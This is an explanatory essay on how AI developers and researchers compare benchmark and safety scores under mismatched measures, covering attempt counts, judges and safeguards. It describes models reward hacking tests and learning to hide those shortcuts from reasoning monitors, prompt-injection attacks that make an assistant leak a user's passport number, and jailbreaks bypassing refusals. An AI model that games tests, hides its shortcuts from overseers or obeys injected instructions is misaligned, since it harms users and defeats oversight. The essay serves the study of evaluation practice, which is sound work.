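In September 2026, OpenAI changed several numbers in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra after publishing it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reconstructed the changes from archived copies of the page. The table shows some of them. GPT-5.6 Sol is Astra's predecessor, and Fable 5.1 is a model from Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival.

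| Score | First version, September 3 | About three hours later | September 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench (cybersecurity), Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

Astra's FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6%, but its lead over Fable 5.1 went from about 10 points to 20 and then to 15 because Fable 5.1's score changed.

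OpenAI said that most scores vary by a few points with the exact version of the model, the supporting software and the run, and that it had made corrections so that users could "make meaningful comparisons". Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that such late changes are not unusual. The changes didn't all favour Astra. Two Anthropic models gained between one and two points on a healthcare test, and the higher ExploitBench score for Sol made Astra's improvement over its predecessor look smaller.

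The ExploitBench change is the clearest substitution in the set, and OpenAI itself identified it. The company told Forlini that the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy, and that it was considering a return to 5.5%. The number for one configuration had appeared under the name of another, and the error did not benefit the company. Carelessness is therefore at least as plausible as intent for this number, if not for the others.

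The largest gap due to test conditions was on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the Arc Prize Foundation. OpenAI's live post gave Astra 99.99%. In the foundation's independent test, Astra scored 99.9% with an especially powerful harness and 63% with the benchmark's standard one. A harness is the software and tools that surround a model while it works. According to Forlini, 63% was still well ahead of every other publicly released model, so Astra led the field even without the special harness, but the claim that it had practically solved the benchmark depended on that harness.

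Forlini also recalls an older dispute about which model was tested rather than which measure was used. In 2025, Meta denied reports that it had boosted Llama 4's scores by testing an internal version instead of the public one. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results. OpenAI had at least disclosed that its scores came from the best possible conditions and might differ slightly from what ChatGPT users would get.

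### Whether a footnote is enough

Companies often answer such complaints by saying that they disclosed the conditions. xAI wrote "cons@64" next to the 93.3%, Chen mentioned the aggressive settings aloud, and OpenAI's Astra post included the line "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", with more caveats in footnotes. This defence has some merit, because a reader who knows the vocabulary can see that the bars differ. Critics of the Grok 3 chart made their case using figures that xAI and MathArena had published.

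But the Grok 3 case also shows how little of a label reaches the public. The livestream came before any written account. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read commentary on AI, complained in *Go Grok Yourself* that there was no model card and not even a blog post. Even specialists who looked closely at the chart were unsure what the shaded parts of the bars meant. Lambert had to ask in his Interconnects newsletter on the launch, *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap*. Another observer guessed on February 18 that they showed "best of N" scores rather than majority votes.

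Other readers took the height of the bars at face value. Beebom's *Elon Musk Unveils Grok 3; Reasoning Model Beats o3-mini and DeepSeek R1* reported that Grok 3 did "much better" than competing reasoning models on AIME 2025. Even LatestLY's article about the dispute misnamed the measure "cons@24 (consensus@64)".

An accurate label can also leave out information readers need. "Maximum at any effort," for example, doesn't show which effort level produced a given score or what it cost. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that Astra's system card gave "barely any details" about the internal hallucination test, not even the number of questions. Epoch AI had encountered the same problem earlier, when it measured 55% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a set of graduate-level science questions, averaged over 16 runs, compared with a published score of 65%. Epoch attributed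 the difference to test settings but could rarely trace such gaps, because those who publish scores often omit the prompt and the degree of randomness they used.

It seems fairer to judge disclosure by whether the headline claim still holds once a reader takes the label into account. On the Grok 4 charts, Grok 4 still ranks first on AIME without the bars that involved Python, though its lead is smaller. The Grok 3 claim doesn't hold, since the single-attempt scores put o3-mini-high first. A footnote can reasonably explain how a company obtained a result, but it is a poor place for information that reverses the result. Rewording the footnote also can't supply a rival's matching score when it is missing, as o3-mini-high's vote score is.

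By August 2026 xAI's practice looked different, at least in one table. *The table was honest* (Onyx Digital Intelligence, 2026), an unsigned blog post, found that competitors held seven of the ten best scores, printed in bold, on the launch page for Grok 4.6. According to a footnote, xAI used the best self-reported or publicly available result for each rival model. These results come from different testers using different settings, so the comparison still isn't like for like, but choosing each rival's best figure makes the remaining inequality less likely to favor xAI.

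## Documented cases: safety results where the easier measure was quoted

When a developer tests its model for dangerous skills, a low score is good news, whereas in the Grok and FrontierMath disputes a high score was. The flattering measure is then the one that gives a lower score, such as the success rate with one attempt instead of several, or the average run's score instead of the best run's.

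In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, which tracks AI companies' safety practices, accused OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind of underestimating their models, partly by counting attempts this way. His larger complaint was that the companies seldom explain why their published scores, many of them high, show that a model is safe. He calls his examples of weak testing "cherry-picked" because too little was public for a systematic study, so they show that the problem existed but not how common it was.

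### Google DeepMind's AI research test

RE-Bench, a benchmark from the independent evaluator METR, consists of seven machine learning problems that each take a skilled person several hours. One is to make a training script run faster while still producing the same model. Google used five of the seven to judge whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could automate AI research or greatly speed it up, leaving out two that need internet access. A score of 0 matches the poor but valid solution that comes with each problem, and a score of 1 matches a good solution by the problem's author.

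According to Stein-Perlman, Google first reported a score of about 0.15 based on single attempts, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. The May 9 version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives 0.73 and notes that the company had corrected the result, "recalculated using METR's methodology". The card's text still uses the old measure, putting the model at "roughly 10-30% of human expert performance" on average. Both figures describe the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the nearly fivefold rise was not due to a better model.

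*Gemini 2.5*, Google's later technical report, explains the method. The model gets 32 hours per problem, which can be divided into many short runs or a few long ones. Google tried 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours. To estimate the best result of 43 runs, it made 64 runs, repeatedly drew random samples of 43 from them, and took the top score in each sample.

Taking the top score is reasonable here because the model can usually see its score as it works, so a real user could keep the best run without knowing the answer in advance. Google averaged the runs on the one problem where the score is hidden. This addresses the usual objection to counting the best of many tries, that it credits a model with successes nobody could have identified.

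Google's verdict stayed the same after the correction, but its reasons changed. In the May card, it argued that the model was "still far from matching human performance" and cited its "poor median performance". The median run may well have been poor, but the 0.73 beside that claim didn't measure it. In the technical report, the best runs scored between 50% and 125% of the best human solutions, and beat them on two problems. Google then said it had set its alert threshold above human level because RE-Bench problems are short, need little background and should be unusually easy for AI.

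This argument is plausible, since the benchmark covers only a small part of AI research, but it is hard to check. The report describes the threshold only as "a specific average score over all challenges", so readers can't compare the model's score with it or tell whether Google chose it before or after seeing the higher number.

Google tested a coding skill it was advertising more generously than it tested, until the correction, a research skill it hoped to rule out. The March version's 63.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, came from a form of best-of-n, in which the setup generates several solutions and the model chooses among them. Before the correction, Google used single attempts to test the research skill.

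The hacking tests are evidence against a deliberate pattern, because Google counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded, which makes the model look more dangerous. In the May card, Google called these results a "solve rate" without giving the number of tries, which it added in the technical report. On the main set, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 30 to 50 tries per challenge, while the other models had 10 to 30. A challenge that a model solves on 3% of tries has a 26% chance of counting as solved after 10 tries and a 78% chance after 50. The extra tries may therefore explain some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's improvement over its predecessors, including on the hardest challenges, where it solved 6 out of 12.

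A third rule seems to apply to situational awareness, a model's ability to work out facts about its own circumstances and use them. The report says Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 2 of 11 such challenges, but also says it had no successes in 50 trials on 8 of them. It must have succeeded at least once on the other three, so its score would have been 3 of 11 under the rule used for hacking.

### Anthropic's ten-attempt rule

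Anthropic once planned to count an AI research task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. It reasoned that a model with a 10% success rate could probably be improved to a much higher rate without much difficulty, and Stein-Perlman quotes this reasoning with approval. The rule is meant to measure how close a model is to a dangerous skill, and a model that occasionally succeeds at a task is close. By 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI were both giving their models a single attempt at such tasks.

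A model that succeeds at a task 10% of the time will fail all ten tries about 35% of the time, so a ten-try rule would miss about a third of the tasks it was designed to catch. Catching 95% of them would take 29 tries.

Stein-Perlman quotes no explanation for the switch to single attempts, but there are reasons to use them. They cost less to run, match how companies usually report other skills, and show what someone would get if they couldn't tell a good output from a bad one. The last reason is weaker for AI research, where the work often comes with a visible score, as on most of RE-Bench.

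Changing the scoring rule also changes what a threshold means. If a company kept its alarm threshold at 50% but went from allowing ten attempts per task to allowing one, the alarm would become much harder to trigger. A model with a 10% chance of solving each task on any given attempt would trigger it under the old rule but not under the new one.

Another of Stein-Perlman's examples may also involve the counting rule. On part of RE-Bench, Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had earlier measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6 on the same problems. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were "not directly comparable" with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic was worse at bringing out the model's abilities. That could be right, but Google's experience shows that METR's way of combining runs can multiply a score several times over, and the three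 scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Some of his readers disagreed about how much this matters. One argued that these tests require neither long memory nor learning on the job, so models already look better on them than they would in real work, and underestimating the models a little does less harm. This is a fair point about what a score means for the real world, but it doesn't help anyone compare two scores produced under different rules. Another thought the cybersecurity scores were clearly too low, since their own team was using Claude Sonnet 4 to find previously unknown security flaws.

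### A tie on the virology test

The Virology Capabilities Test, made by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, measures how well models find what has gone wrong in laboratory procedures. In its report on o3, OpenAI reported a score of 59% for both o3 and the older o1, which suggests that o3 was no better at this.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) attributes the tie between o3 and o1 in OpenAI's results to the answer format. OpenAI asked the models to choose one correct answer from a list. SecureBio recommends a much harder version, in which the model has to identify every correct answer. When SecureBio tested the models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

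| Answer format | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one correct answer (OpenAI) | 59% | 59% |
| Identify all correct answers (SecureBio) | 35% | 44% |

Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have hit its ceiling, the point at which better models stop getting better scores. If so, the 59% hid the improvement without understating the level of ability. Both models scored higher on the easier version, so anyone worried about absolute ability would find 59% more alarming than 44%, and only the comparison between the two models was reassuring.

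OpenAI has a good defence here. It named the single-answer format in its report, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards. OpenAI had also made another biology test harder by replacing multiple choice with open-ended questions, and Reed and colleagues praise how clearly it explained that change. Stein-Perlman quotes OpenAI's warning that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The two rows of the table may also not be strictly comparable, because OpenAI used an early version of the test with a slightly different set of questions.

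Reed and colleagues disclose that their audit also contains an unequal comparison. They added human experts' scores to Google's chart of biology results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for scale. On the virology test, the experts had taken the harder version and Gemini the easier one, so the chart exaggerates how well Gemini did relative to the experts. Before finishing the audit, Reed and colleagues sent their assessments to the safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and invited them to object.

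### Meta's hacking tests and better elicitation

Meta reported low scores for language models on a set of cybersecurity tests and took them as evidence that the models were not dangerous. Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, letting the model reason step by step and use tools. According to Stein-Perlman, the score on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%.

This resembles the Google case on a larger scale, but the researchers who repeated Meta's tests changed what the model could do, while Google changed how it counted the results. A reviewer can tell the two apart by checking whether the first tester's records would have been enough to produce the second number. Detailed records of many runs are enough to calculate both an average and a best score, but Meta's records couldn't show what the model would have done with tools it didn't have in those tests.

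Meta's fault was a weak test, so a better label wouldn't have repaired its claim either. "5%, without tools or step-by-step reasoning" describes the result accurately but doesn't support Meta's conclusion, because people who want to misuse a model will give it tools. Stein-Perlman believes that the model was in fact not dangerous. If so, Meta reached a true conclusion by a bad argument. In the next edition of its tests, Meta acknowledged the missing tools and reasoning as a limitation but kept the same method.

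Allowing more attempts is part of elicitation, but it also changes what the score measures. If a second team provides better tools and also counts a task as solved when any of 20 attempts succeeds, both changes contribute to the increase in the score. Readers can separate the two effects only if the team also publishes single-attempt scores with the better tools.

The virology test falls somewhere in between by the same check. Nobody could recalculate the harder score from the models' single answers, so SecureBio had to run the test again, but it gave the models no extra help. The benchmark's name covered two different measures.

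### Results before and after safeguards

Some scores are low because the model refuses to answer. If a test of dangerous knowledge counts refusals as wrong answers, a model that can explain how to make a weapon but refuses gets the same score as one that can't.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that developers should report test results from both before and after safeguards are added. The first set measures what the model can do, and therefore how much harm could follow if someone bypassed its protections or stole it, while the second measures whether the protections work. The study illustrates the difference by testing four models on their knowledge of potentially dangerous chemistry, and on the same questions rewritten as realistic requests from someone trying to make a chemical weapon.

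| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | under 15% |

o1 appears to have as much dangerous knowledge as GPT-4o, but its compliance rate is as low as Gemini 1.5 Pro's. Its apparent safety depends on its refusals, so an attacker who bypassed them could get considerably more dangerous information from o1 than from Gemini 1.5 Pro. Quoting o1's low compliance rate as evidence that it lacks dangerous knowledge would be a serious metric substitution.

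Bowen and colleagues explain that they also had to substitute a measure, because they had no access to the models without safeguards. They measured knowledge with questions mild enough that the models would answer them. They also describe their cut-offs for acceptable risk as arbitrary, so the table illustrates an argument and does not rank the models' safety.

At the time, companies differed in whether they reported results with safeguards, without them, or both. OpenAI published both for o1. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without defining the term, and gave no results for the versions with safeguards. Google reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. Comparing Anthropic's scores with Google's therefore meant comparing a low-refusal model with a safeguarded one, which favored Google.

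The distinction became more important during 2025. By August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all acknowledged that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. From then on, their case for releasing those models depended on safeguards rather than low capability scores.

OpenAI relied on GPT-5.5 to refuse dangerous cybersecurity requests from ordinary users, while vetted users could get more help. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, UK AISI tested these safeguards separately from the model's hacking ability and, after six hours of expert work, found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets around the refusals in general. OpenAI says it has addressed the problem. A low compliance rate on plainly worded requests would not have revealed this weakness, because the experts kept trying after the first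 refusal.

### Attempt counts in prompt-injection tests

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something a model will read, such as an email or a web page, hoping the model will obey them. An attacker can often send more than one email, so the number of attempts matters a great deal. Anthropic and Google both publish success rates for these attacks, but their figures measure different things.

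| Model and setting | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, email assistant | The best hidden instruction works, with one try in each of 500 conversations | 30.8% to 63.8%, depending on the attack method |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen, no safeguards | One attempt works | 17.8% |
| The same | An attack works by the 200th attempt | 78.6% |
| The same, with safeguards | An attack works by the 200th attempt | 57.1% |
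| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment, no safeguards | Any of 200 attempts works | 0% |

In Google's test, the attacker tries to make Gemini email a user's passport number to an outsider. Software queries the model many times to find an effective hidden instruction, and Google then tries the most successful one on conversations not used in the search. The same text has to work against users the attacker knows nothing about, with one try per user. The published rate therefore measures how often the best single attack succeeds, not the share of users a persistent attacker could reach.

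Google tested three attack methods. The best succeeded in 63.8% of conversations, so at least one of the three would succeed in somewhere between 63.8% and 100% of them. The true figure depends on how often the methods succeed in the same conversations, which the three separate rates don't show.

According to VentureBeat, the source of the figures in the table, Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 breaks its results down by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. This makes substitution easy to spot. Quoting only the 17.8% would leave out a rate more than four times as high for the same model in the same setting, and the 0% applies to a different kind of product. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate by about 21 points, but attackers still succeeded more than half the time.

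As with the Codex scores, a reader couldn't have calculated the 78.6% from the 17.8%. All 200 attempts failed in about a fifth of the scenarios, so the risk must have been concentrated in the others. The set of scenarios may also have been small. The two 200-attempt rates match 11 out of 14 and 8 out of 14, and if there were only 14 scenarios, each one accounted for about 7 percentage points.

A summary of a later Anthropic report has made one of its figures ambiguous. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside prompt-injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. A summary of the card by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) highlights a different test, of attacks on coding tasks, and gives an attack success rate of 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. It adds "200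 attempts/scenario".

The 0.41% figure could mean that 0.41% of individual attempts succeeded, or that attackers succeeded in 0.41% of scenarios within 200 attempts. If it is a rate per attempt, an attacker who made 200 attempts could succeed in as many as 56% of scenarios, or 99% for Opus 4.8. If it is a rate per scenario, it already accounts for repeated attempts, and the protection is very strong. The per-scenario reading requires at least about 240 scenarios, because with fewer, a single success would exceed 0.41%. A reader who knew the number of scenarios could therefore check whether that reading is possible.

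Changing the test can also make scores incomparable. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports better resistance to prompt injection than Sonnet 4.6 had, "assessed, in part, using a new benchmark". The comparison is sound where both models were tested on the new benchmark, but not if Sonnet 5's new score is compared with one from Sonnet 4.6's original report.

### Counting only the shortcuts a model mentions

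A safety score can also improve because a model stops mentioning what it does. Suppose a model takes shortcuts on 300 of 1,000 programming tasks, for instance by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. On 200 of those tasks, it mentions the shortcut in its written reasoning, the text where it works through a problem before answering. The developer then trains the model with a penalty for any shortcut mentioned in this text.

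Afterwards, the model still takes shortcuts on 300 tasks, but the number of tasks on which it mentions them has fallen by 75%, from 200 to 50. The number on which it takes them without mentioning them has risen from 100 to 250. Announcing a 75% fall in shortcuts would be a metric substitution, because the figure measures only how often the model mentions them.

To discover the rise, the developer must detect shortcuts without relying on the model to admit them, for example by inspecting the finished code. A developer that checked only the written reasoning could report the 75% fall in good faith.

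## Published comparisons re-run with one measure

Readers of a model report can often see that two scores use different rules, but they can seldom work out what the scores would have been under the same rule. A few researchers have rerun the tests to find out. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft did this for attack success rates, in a position paper that supports its argument with new experiments on two published studies.

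### Two conditions for a fair comparison

Suppose a new attack succeeds on 65% of the harmful requests in a test and an older attack succeeds on 40%. Anyone who concludes that the new attack is better is making a claim about requests and responses outside the test, so the two scores matter only as estimates of how the attacks perform more broadly.

Chouldechova and colleagues therefore set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the two quantities being estimated to be comparable. A success rate based on one try per request isn't comparable to one that counts a success if any of several hundred tries works, and testing more requests only measures the mismatch more precisely. The second, measurement validity, requires each score to accurately measure the quantity it stands for. A score can fail this condition if the judge makes mistakes or if the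 test requests aren't harmful.

Both conditions also depend on a sensible definition of an unsafe response. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that defining it as one that "contains the word 'hibiscus'" would be precise but useless.

Using the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. A developer can run the same benchmark on two versions of a model and still get an invalid comparison if the newer version was trained on the questions. A test of toxic speech in Canada needs different procedures for English and French, but the results can still be comparable if both procedures use the same definition of toxic speech.

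### 392 responses against one

In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared their new attack with an established one on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. They reported attack success rates of 0.89 for the new attack and 0.31 for the established one, with the same judge scoring both.

For the new attack, they collected eight responses to each request under each of 49 settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words, 392 in all. A scoring program picked the most promising response, and the request counted as a success if the judge agreed. For the established attack, they generated one response per request, which the judge checked. So the 0.89 is a best-of-392 result, while the 0.31 is a single-attempt result. Chouldechova and colleagues found that picking with a scoring program lowers the rate only modestly compared with letting the judge check every response, so they treat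 the 0.89 as roughly the share of requests for which at least one of the 392 responses succeeded.

A fairer comparison would give the established attack 392 chances too. Chouldechova and colleagues suggested a way to do this but did not carry it out, so the like-for-like figure is still missing. Instead, they tested where the new attack's high score came from. They took the same 100 requests and 49 settings and generated 49 responses to each request under each setting, or 240,100 responses per model. For each setting, they calculated the success rate for a single response and the share of requests for which at least one of the 49 responses succeeded.

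On the 13B model, the single-response rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest levels of randomness, while the any-success rate rose as randomness increased.

Both can be true because the any-success rate, like pass@k, also depends on how the successes are spread across requests. With more randomness, many requests became less likely to succeed on one try, while others went from practically no chance to a small chance, which is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 tries.

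Huang and colleagues concluded that some settings make a model more vulnerable. The re-run partly contradicts this, since most settings made little difference to a single response on the 13B model. But on the smaller 7B Chat model, the single-response rate rose more noticeably with randomness, so repetition may not explain the whole effect there.

The single-response rate of about 0.2 is also lower than the 0.31 that Huang and colleagues reported for the established attack. The ranking might therefore reverse on single attempts, but the two figures come from separate experiments.

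*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) did find a reversal when it compared two attacks on Vicuna, another open model, using 50 requests. The first attack succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 responses per request, and the second succeeded on 32% with one response. When both were allowed up to five responses, the second succeeded on 66% and the first on 16%. The second attack's gain came only from the extra responses. The first attack's drop is harder to interpret because Nguyen and colleagues also cut its number of separate searches from five to one. They did not repeat the experiment and do not claim statistical significance.

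### Repetition without an attack

Chouldechova and colleagues also re-ran part of a large comparison by Chu and colleagues, who had tested 17 attacks on eight models. Chu and colleagues counted an attack as successful on a request if any of about 50 attempts worked, but for their baseline they sent each request only once, unmodified. The re-run sent the same 160 unmodified requests 50 times each to Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in the original study, with a high randomness setting.

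| Requests to Llama 2 7B Chat | Attempts per request | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, original baseline | 1 | 0.31 |
| Unmodified, re-run | 50 | 0.83 |
| Best of the 17 attacks, original study | about 50 | 0.88 (± 0.04) |

The best attack's lead over the baseline shrinks from 57 points to 5 when both get about the same number of attempts. Most of the other attacks scored below 0.6 on this model, well under the rate for plain repetition.

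Chouldechova and colleagues caution that they used a different judge from the original study, so the 0.83 and the 0.88 aren't directly comparable, although they expect the two judges to agree on most responses. With a gap of only 5 points, even a small disagreement could matter, so the re-run can't settle whether the best attack beats simple repetition. It does show that a single unmodified attempt was far too weak a baseline.

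Some of the 160 requests were not harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's usage policy and found that answering would clearly break the policy in one case, be borderline in seven, and clearly be allowed in two. Chu and colleagues had cited the high success rates in this category as evidence that models were breaking the policy. Using equal attempt counts doesn't make that claim valid, because the success rate partly measures models' willingness to answer permitted questions.

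### How an imperfect judge separates equal systems

Even when two tests use the same requests and the same number of attempts, the judge can create a difference between them. For a test with one response per request, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

reported rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Recall and the false positive rate here describe the judge, with truly harmful responses as the positives.

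In the paper's example, two systems each produce harmful responses half the time, and the judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly. Yet the reported attack success rate is 0.46 for one system and 0.60 for the other. The counts in the table follow from these figures.

| Out of 100 responses | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 50 | 50 |
| Harmful and flagged by the judge | 38 | 45 |
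| Harmless but flagged by the judge | 8 | 15 |
| Total flagged (reported rate) | 46 | 60 |
| Judged correctly | 80 | 80 |

The judge misses more harmful responses from System A and wrongly flags more harmless ones from System B. Its overall accuracy is 80% for both systems, so reporting only that figure would hide the difference.

Automatic judges behave differently on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which two automatic judges often mistook a safe behavior of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error that was rare with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, which reversed the order of the two models.

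Changing a single judge's instructions can also change the result. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tried 12 versions of the instructions and got harmful-response rates for DeepSeek V3 from 13.3% to 37.5%. Across six models, the rate varied by an average of 13.4 points, and still by 10.8 points among instructions that differed only in wording.

Judge errors become more serious when a single harmful response in many tries counts as a failure. Nguyen and colleagues note that choosing among many responses can amplify false positives. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently each time. If the tester collected 392 responses to each request, a model that never gives a harmful response would appear to fail on 98% of requests.

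Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unmodified requests 100 times each to Llama 2 7B Chat. When any response without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, the success rate was 100%. A trained classifier gave 80%, and a language model that graded the content of the responses gave 50%. From their own informal reading, they estimated about 42%. Some of the responses counted as successes in the higher figures were incoherent and merely repeated words from the request.

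If a tester knows the judge's error rates, the formula can be turned round:

true rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

This gives the correct 50% for both systems in the table. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the error rates from a sample of human-labelled responses. The sample has to include responses from each system. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing models is more fragile than scoring one, because a correction may suit one model better than another. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge's error rates can't in general be carried over from one AI agent to another. Applying System B's error rates to System A would give A a "corrected" rate of 27% and widen the false gap between the two from 14 points to 23.

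### A best-of-n score that was really a majority vote

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) describes a metric substitution in its own analysis code. The paper tests whether elaborate methods for making a model reason longer beat a majority vote over repeated attempts when both generate the same amount of text. One of these methods is a form of best-of-n, in which the model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem and then picks the one it considers most likely to be correct.

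The code scored each method according to what its records contained. If a record held a list of solutions, the code took the most common answer. That was right for a method in which several copies of the model debate and then vote, but the best-of-eight records also held a list, so the code scored that method by majority vote instead of using the model's choice.

Nothing in the results looked odd. Best-of-eight scored 0.3 to 3.2 points above the equal-cost baseline, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Mirzaei noticed the error only after calculating, for another part of the paper, how often the model's own pick was correct. The main table's best-of-eight score should have matched that figure, but it matched the majority-vote figure to the decimal place in all four combinations of model and benchmark.

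With the correct scoring, best-of-eight was 4.9 to 14.1 points below voting, the baseline it had seemed to roughly match. The difference was significant in three of the four combinations. The table compares these two ways of choosing an answer from the same eight solutions, and includes a larger model that Mirzaei also tested. The questions are 150 grade-school problems from GSM8K and 150 competition problems from MATH-500.

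| Model size and benchmark | Model picks the answer | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| 1.5 billion, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% |
| 3 billion, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% |
| 3 billion, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% |
| 7 billion, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% |
| 7 billion, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% |

At 7 billion parameters, the gap is small enough to be chance, so the corrected conclusion holds only for the two smaller models.

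The faulty pass@k that Jiang and colleagues describe has a similar cause, because the code treats a list of checks as a list of attempts. In both cases, the formula is correct but the software applies it to the wrong kind of record.

After finding the error, Mirzaei wrote a second program to recalculate the results without the original analysis code, and all 96 of its checks agreed with the paper. Mirzaei notes that the two programs use the same grading code and records, so they could still share a mistake. One old number also seems to remain in the appendix, where a passage about a different fault gives best-of-eight a score of 58.0% for the smallest model on MATH-500. That is the majority-vote score, and the correct one is 46.7%.

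### What re-runs can establish, and why they are rare

A re-run can show how far off a particular comparison was, and in which direction, but not how common such errors are. Chouldechova and colleagues chose studies that illustrated their argument, and Mirzaei came across the scoring error by chance.

Safety tests can still provide useful evidence despite these errors. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, accepts the criticism of attack success rates but calls it qualitative because it doesn't calculate how much a given test can prove. A model that gives harmful responses to 1% of requests has less than a 5% chance of giving no harmful responses to 299 independent requests. Finding no harmful responses in a test of that size is therefore evidence against a harm rate of 1% or more, but not evidence about what happens when someone asks the same question 300 times.

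Published results can sometimes be re-scored without running the models again. *Rollout Cards* (2026) scored publicly archived outputs from AI agents under more than one reporting rule. This works only if the records contain enough attempts. With the judge's verdict on all 392 responses to each request, anyone could calculate a single-response success rate for Huang and colleagues' new attack, but the established attack's single responses couldn't be used to calculate how often at least one of 392 would succeed.

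Records detailed enough to re-run a comparison with one measure are scarce. Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments because the existing logs were not enough, and found that papers often define attack success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 16 sources claiming that a compressed model performs as well as the original. None had released the question-by-question results behind the claim, although such a file would typically be only a few megabytes. *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (2026) examined research on diagnosing software failures, where none of 21 papers with checkable releases had published case-by-case outputs for every method on every dataset in its main comparison. Neither audit covered safety tests, and the second used a convenience sample.

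Without such records, a critic has to pay for new runs. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared collection of more than 200,000 test results, estimates that reproducing the runs behind them would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Even then, the original conditions may be impossible to match, because 98% of the entries don't name the service or software that ran the model.

New runs may also fail to reproduce the old ones exactly. Chouldechova and colleagues had to change the numerical format in Huang and colleagues' code because the original was unstable on their machines. One setting that should have produced the same response every time sometimes produced different ones.

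## How often it happens: counts of errors in papers and quotations

No one appears to have published a rate for metric substitution itself. Measuring it would require sampling claims, tracing each to the result behind it, and counting how many name the wrong measure or compare unlike measures. Baygin and colleagues wrote a protocol for auditing how often problems with metrics occur in published studies, but did not carry it out.

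Researchers have counted several related errors, such as scores that contradict each other, citations that misstate their source, and clinical trials that report a different outcome from the one they planned. Some of these counts probably include metric substitutions, but the researchers didn't count those separately.

### Scores that contradict each other

*The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* (Shepperd, Guo and colleagues, 2019) provides the closest count. It covers 49 papers on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs, and uses a tool called DConfusion to reconstruct the confusion table behind each of 2,456 results. If no table fits both the reported scores and the dataset, the paper must contain an error.

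The invented filter that blocked 170 of 1,000 messages shows how this test can reveal a wrong label. Its recall was 80%, its false positive rate was 10%, and 10% of the messages were harmful. If a paper reported the filter's F1 score of 59% as its precision, a reader could combine that figure with the recall and false positive rate and calculate that 15% of the messages were harmful, which contradicts the 10% given in the description of the test set.

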